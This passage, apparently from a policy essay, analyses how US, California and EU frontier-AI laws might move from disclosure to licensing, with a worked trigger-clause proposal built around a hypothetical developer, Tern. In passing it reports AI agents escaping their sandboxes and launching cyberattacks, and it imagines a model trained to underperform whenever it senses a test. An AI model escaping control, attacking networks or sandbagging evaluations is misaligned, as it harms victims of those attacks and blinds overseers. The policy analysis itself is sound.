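In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the president, but others have said similar things. Bullock calls the June 12 directive a de facto licensing regime, and HSF Kramer warns companies that the threat of sudden export controls makes skipping the voluntary review risky.

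Suppose Tern plans to release its model on March 1 under these arrangements. It can legally do so without anyone's permission, but its managers remember what happened to Anthropic, so in January they show the model to federal officials. If the officials dislike the one success in fifty and ask for a limited launch, Tern will probably agree. Its managers can't look up what success rate would be acceptable, because the government has not published its criteria.

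The two episodes in June were different kinds of control. In Anthropic's case the government acted after the release, so its directive was closer to a power to stop a model than to a license, and it relied on a law written for other purposes. OpenAI's case looks more like a license, since the company waited for clearance before its general release. But OpenAI was complying with a request, and it is unknown what the government would have done if the company had refused. Two cases in one month are also weak evidence of a lasting system. The largest developers now seem to have strong reasons to seek permission, but these cases don't show that the law requires it.

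These improvised controls lack the protections that a licensing statute would normally have. Anthropic had no hearing before it had to act, and critics have questioned whether the directive was legal. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian teams had lost access. Conner fears that officials could secretly favor a political party or a friendly company when they decide who gets a model first. Howard has a similar fear about a licensing board, but secrecy and the absence of rules make the danger greater here than under a statute. Conner still wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it must disclose the restriction and courts can review it.

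The directive also conflicted with the government's own policy. A week earlier, the administration had issued a memorandum meant to prevent any company from switching off an AI system that American forces depend on. As Just Security points out, the directive made Anthropic cut off allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might regulate badly, and June 2026 is a good example. It is less clear that disclosure would have prevented this. No federal disclosure law existed, and the administration had already discarded the Biden-era plan to collect developers' test results, so the federal government never tried disclosure as a first stage. Officials who had spent a year or two reading such results might have known whether Fable's flaw was unusual before they gave Anthropic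 90 minutes to act.

The more serious difficulty for people who want disclosure first is that the government imposed strict control before the disclosure stage had finished. In June, when SB 53 had been in force for just over five months, one department took Fable 5 off the market with 90 minutes' notice. It never fully explained why, and it lifted the restriction less than three weeks later. A plan to gather evidence, build an agency and then legislate assumes that lawmakers will decide when strict control begins.

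### What moved California

California is a fairer test than Washington because it had a disclosure law in force. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some he vetoed in 2024. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to public alarm over AI, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped and carried out cyberattacks. The recommendations came out on November 18. The details below come from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

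| | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets a minimum for all developers |
| Outside checks | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Emergency powers | None | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
| AI that designs its successors | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing power they devote to it |

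As the governor's office summarizes them, the proposals combine independent verification with the power to order a stop. They would license auditors but would not require Tern to get the state's permission for every model. They also address Bullock's worry about auditors who compete to please their customers. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, and the recommendations suggest officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

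The governor's office explains the proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped their tests and companies' efforts to have AI build new AI. Nick Maduros, the official whose agency wrote the report, said that "recent events" had shown the need for more oversight. Confidential filings under SB 53 may also have influenced the recommendations, but the public cannot know.

SB 53 contributed in two other ways. It gave legislators a visible failure, because the reporting threshold was hard to defend once Snow had testified that the year's most famous AI incident fell below it. The chemicals law of 1976 and the drug law of 1906 helped bring about their own replacements in much the same way. SB 53 also gave everyone a text to amend, and it is easier for a company to support a change to a law it already follows than to support a new regulator. In his order, Newsom asked for independent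 verification of the frameworks that SB 53 already requires. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked for amendments that would require developers to monitor models for attacks on other organizations during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Some evidence supports the opposite view, that a weak law reduces the pressure for a stronger one. When Mission Local asked in September about Newsom's veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson answered that the question ignored SB 53, which Newsom signed the year after the veto. His office was using the milder law as a defense, much as critics of disclosure predict. That defense lasted only until Newsom's order later that month, but it might have lasted for years if the agents had stayed in their sandbox.

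Some supporters of SB 1047 think its veto set California back about two years. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his reading is reasonable, since SB 1047 required audits and a way to shut models down. The complaint is about the veto rather than SB 53, which passed only after the stronger bill had failed. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53 and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

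On September 4, the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws jointly asked the leading developers to negotiate a voluntary safety pact with independent verification. They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but they doubted that the next law would arrive in time. They wrote that AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

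In an NBC exit poll, most respondents called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and they plan to question AI companies about how they disclose safety incidents. In California, legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The state's first public summary of incident reports is due the same month. It may well be nearly empty, because the attack that did most to prompt the new proposals did not count as an incident.

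## Statutory clauses that keep a sequence moving

Starting with disclosure works only if someone later acts on the reports. Lawmakers who pass a disclosure law can't control how the next legislature votes, but they can specify what evidence officials will receive, who has to study it, and what happens if nobody reaches a decision. Drafters in California, Washington and Brussels have tried several ways of doing this.

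### Specifying what companies report

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to each developer. To make results comparable, a legislature could prescribe a test or let an agency do it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, leaves it to an agency. As Bullock explains, the Commerce Department could regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of companies' frameworks and of the documents they publish with each model. The department might then make every developer run the same network test and report the result the same way.

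Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), also from June, proposes a standard for the report as a whole. Every six months a developer would publish an assessment of its models' risks. An outsider reading it should reach about the same conclusion as someone with access to everything the developer knew. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review of the developer's reasoning and omissions. The review would expose a developer that hid bad results, but it wouldn't make two developers' results comparable, because each would still choose its own tests.

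A developer that knows a prescribed test in advance can prepare its model for it, so the agency would need staff who notice when the test no longer works.

### Reviews that end in a recommendation

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider new technical developments, thresholds in federal and international rules, and whether a company could tell before training a model if the law would cover it.

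The department could use this review to warn legislators that the threshold of 10^26 operations is too high. But the review only covers which companies fall under the law, so the department has no duty to consider whether those companies should be required to have an audit or a license. The legislature can also ignore the department's advice, which would leave the old definitions in place.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a more ambitious review in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and could not release a model unless they did. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. Tern could release its model after cooperating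 with the tests, whatever the results, but Congress would soon have those results and a proposal for responding to them.

This bill, which has not passed, is very close to a statutory version of transparency-first sequencing. Even if it passed, Congress would still have to enact the plan, or the testing program would end after seven years.

A recommendation has more force if it takes effect unless lawmakers reject it. Congress used this method for military base closures, which members had strong local reasons to delay. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and once the president approved it, the list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. Congress let all four lists stand. California could likewise provide that a new computing threshold takes effect each July unless the legislature votes it down, though courts might object to an agency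 having so much say over a statute's scope.

### Rules that an agency can change

Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier safety provisions of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The rules would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for outside verifiers, and define when a modified model or framework needs fresh treatment.

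The bill divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a framework, register, and have its compliance audited every year. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed verifier, who continually assesses whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

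If Tern had spent $2 billion on AI over three years, its revenue of $800 million would put it in the middle tier. An auditor would check that it had followed its framework, but no verifier would have to judge whether one success in fifty was acceptable.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower its threshold of 10^25 operations and apply the stricter duties to a model below it. That freedom could also let the Commission weaken the law without a vote in the European Parliament.

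Agencies often miss deadlines for writing rules, as the long delays to Form PF and the PFAS reports suggest. If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, large developers would keep writing frameworks without a federal minimum. Congress dealt with this problem in a 1984 hazardous waste law. The law banned dumping untreated waste on land, one group of wastes at a time, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by fixed dates. Companies that relied on landfills therefore needed the agency to finish, and it issued the last main group of standards by its deadline in May 1990. Similarly, if the minimum requirements weren't ready after 180 days, an AI law could bar large developers from releasing new models until they were. The largest companies would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

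An agency can't use a rule to give itself a power that Congress didn't grant. Bullock points to a gap in the June draft, under which a developer might hire its auditor, open its records, and then do nothing when the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. The agency could try to fill the gap by rule, but Bullock thinks courts have become so skeptical of broad readings of agency powers that Congress should say in the statute what happens after such a finding.

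### Expiry dates

The June draft would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the freeze and the federal transparency and audit duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would want to keep the freeze and safety groups would want to keep the audits, so both would have a reason to negotiate a new law. If they failed, states could again enforce any frozen laws they had not repealed. By contrast, Congress set no expiry date when it preempted state securities review in 1996.

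Congress might still renew the freeze without adding anything stricter. If it let everything expire, auditors would lose their legal role just as officials had begun to learn from their reports. Ball's draft avoids that problem by letting only the preemption expire.

Three years may also be too long. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wrote his own frontier AI bill, calls it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bullock objects to the June draft mainly because it would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be much easier to see. He expects Congress to have more trouble passing a second law than the states would, so a framework designed for 2026 could last indefinitely.

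The sponsors never introduced the draft as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors' July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date for its preemption.

### Stop powers held in reserve

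A disclosure law can also give officials a power they don't expect to use right away. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a company was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised use of export controls in June 2026.

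This power would let the government act in an emergency before any licensing system existed, but it depends on someone alerting the secretary. A licensed verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. However, only very large developers must have a verifier, so the secretary might never hear about Tern's model. The secretary could also receive a warning and not act. An order that nobody renewed would lapse even if the danger remained.

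The power described in Anthropic's June framework would be easier to use. An agency could act if a developer had failed to publish a required report, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator assessed the risk of catastrophic harm as significant. The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

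If Tern gave its evaluator only two days with the model, the agency could therefore block Tern's next release without proving that either model was dangerous. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could forbid the agency from relying on its own view of the risk, or make it ask a court for each remedy. The evaluator's judgment would then matter a great deal, and developers would look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

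The company later turned its framework into a draft bill and gave it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a much narrower power to halt models than in some of the June options. The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A judge who heard that Tern's model had broken into one simulated network in fifty attempts could reasonably decide the department had not proved its case. The draft would protect companies well against arbitrary orders, but it puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the government.

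The EU approved every stage of its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in 2024, so the power to enforce them could start later without a second vote. Developers of these models have had duties under the act since August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines and with orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, started a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. But lawmakers can still postpone a stage before it starts. The act's separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

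### A floor instead of a ceiling

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act contains a clause that would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause would probably also block the independent testing and 48-hour reporting deadline that California's agencies recommended in November, though perhaps not the power to order a shutdown.

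If a court struck down the federal reporting duties for forcing companies to speak, a ceiling like this might still bar state laws, even though those duties were its justification. One sentence making each provision void if the other is struck down would prevent this, but the bill as introduced doesn't have one.

On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that uses "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but the full text had not been released ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without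 him. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one.

A federal floor would let states keep legislating while Congress did not act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies a new dispute that a floor creates, over who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours, but only of incidents that hurt someone, while federal law required reports of every loss of control within 72 hours. A company could sue, arguing that the state law's narrower coverage made it weaker overall despite its shorter deadline, and the state might spend years defending it.

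At the December discussion Keith describes, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts under ordinary rules. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that differing state rules burden small businesses most. His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety, where the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford lawyers in every state.

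### What inaction would produce

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Next step | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yearly advice on definitions | State legislature | The old definitions stay |
| Great American AI Act draft | Split into separate bills | Renewal after three years | Congress | Federal transparency and audit duties end, and so does the freeze on state laws |
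| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Not passed, rewrite under way | Agency rules within 180 days, and emergency orders if needed | Under Secretary for rules, commerce secretary for orders | Frameworks have no federal minimum, and models stay on sale |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Plan for permanent oversight within 360 days | Congress | Testing ends after seven years |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Court order against a dangerous model | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Models stay on sale |
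| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Use of powers that began in August 2026 | European Commission | Models stay on sale |

None of these texts would make a license required without further action. A trigger clause could, because it brings a stricter duty into force when a stated measurement occurs.

### A trigger clause for network attacks

The EU's AI Act already has a trigger based on computing power. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. A clause triggered by a dangerous ability would be more useful but much harder to write.

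Suppose Congress wanted to license models that can break into corporate networks without human help. A clause could require every developer above 10^25 operations to submit a new model to CAISI, the federal testing center, 90 days before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. CAISI would remove the model's filters and run 400 attempts on simulated networks that the developer had never seen. If 40 or more attempts succeeded, the developer would need a license to release the model or use it widely; otherwise, only the disclosure duties would apply.

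Without filters, Tern's model succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts. If that 12 percent rate held, CAISI would record about 48 successes in 400 attempts, and Tern would need a license. In its application, Tern would have to show that its filters reliably kept the success rate near one in fifty, even when a criminal tried to get around them. Testing without filters makes sense for the license trigger because someone who stole the model could remove them, and because OpenAI had switched off its own filters when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

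The number of attempts matters because luck would decide many cases if there were few. Fifty attempts with a limit of five successes would give the same 10 percent line, but a model with a true success rate of 8 percent would cross it about 37 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 12 percent would stay below it about 27 percent of the time. With 400 attempts, each error rate falls to about 9 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so CAISI would need many different networks rather than 400 attempts on one network.

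Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if CAISI is late. If Tern could then go ahead, as under OpenAI's plan, the clause would in effect stop applying whenever CAISI lacked the funding to finish on time. The clause could instead give CAISI 60 days, then pass the test to a randomly chosen, licensed private evaluator for the remaining 30. If neither had finished by day 90, the model would count as having crossed the line. This default would give Tern reason to hand over the model promptly and to support a proper budget for CAISI. It would also be hard on a company that had done nothing wrong, so Tern should be able to ask a court to order CAISI to finish.

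Tern might dispute the result by arguing that the simulated networks had weak defenses, or that CAISI gave the model tools no customer would have. Developers could raise such objections before any of their models took the test. Tern could also ask for a retest, but the clause should combine the two sets of results and require fewer than 80 successes in 800 attempts. If Tern could retake the test until it passed, a model with a true success rate of 12 percent would have nearly a one in three chance of passing at least once in four tries. A court could check whether CAISI had followed its published method, but it should not have to decide whether 10 percent is an unreasonable risk, since the EPA lost its asbestos ban over a similar standard.

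Avoiding the test may be easier than disputing it. Tern could train the model to fail at hacking whenever it seemed to be under test. CAISI would need permission to retrain the model briefly to see whether the ability came back, and Tern's engineers would need protection if they reported the trick. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Tern could also release a model that scored 35 and improve it a month later, so the clause would have to require a new test after any substantial change. Or it could train a capable model with less than 10^25 operations, so CAISI should be able to require a test of a smaller model that it suspects is dangerous.

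Avoiding the license would be welcome if Tern did it by removing the model's hacking ability so thoroughly that CAISI could not restore it, because the product would then be safer.

The clause would miss any danger that the network test doesn't measure. A model might help someone make a biological weapon and still fail on every network in the test. Congress could add triggers for other abilities, but it would still need a reserve power to order a stop for dangers nobody had thought to test for.

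### Whether a trigger would survive

A legislature can repeal any trigger, and companies would press hardest for repeal just as their models approached the limit. They might not need a repeal, because Congress could instead raise the limit from 40 successes to 80, postpone the start date, or cut CAISI's budget until it could no longer run the test. The EU postponed its high-risk duties only days before they were due to take effect.

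A trigger nevertheless changes who has to win the vote. Without one, supporters of a license need majorities in both chambers, the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Once a trigger is law, opponents need the same support to stop the license. They would also have to vote for repeal when a federal test had just shown, or was about to show, that a model could break into networks. CAISI's budget is the weakest point, because Congress has to approve it every year. The default for late results helps, since cutting that budget would delay releases instead of allowing them.

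The two-period example gives a rough idea of what this is worth. Suppose reports reveal nine in ten high risks, and a trigger raises the chance of action from 0.7 to 0.9 because inaction now leads to a license. The expected cost of starting with disclosure would fall from 60.6 to about 54.5, against 60 for licensing throughout. But a test can also trip when the risk is low, leading to an unnecessary license at a cost of 30. If a low risk tripped the test with probability f, these false alarms would add 0.8 × 30 × f, or 24f, to the expected cost. The total would be about 56.9 if f were 0.1, and starting with disclosure would lose its advantage over licensing throughout once f passed about 0.23.

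A trigger may also make the first law harder to pass, because opponents of licensing will see it as delayed licensing. Some of them might still accept it, since a legislator who thinks models are many years from breaking into real networks gives up little by agreeing to license those that can. A colleague who expects that ability next year gains a great deal from the same clause, so both can vote for it even though they disagree about the timing.
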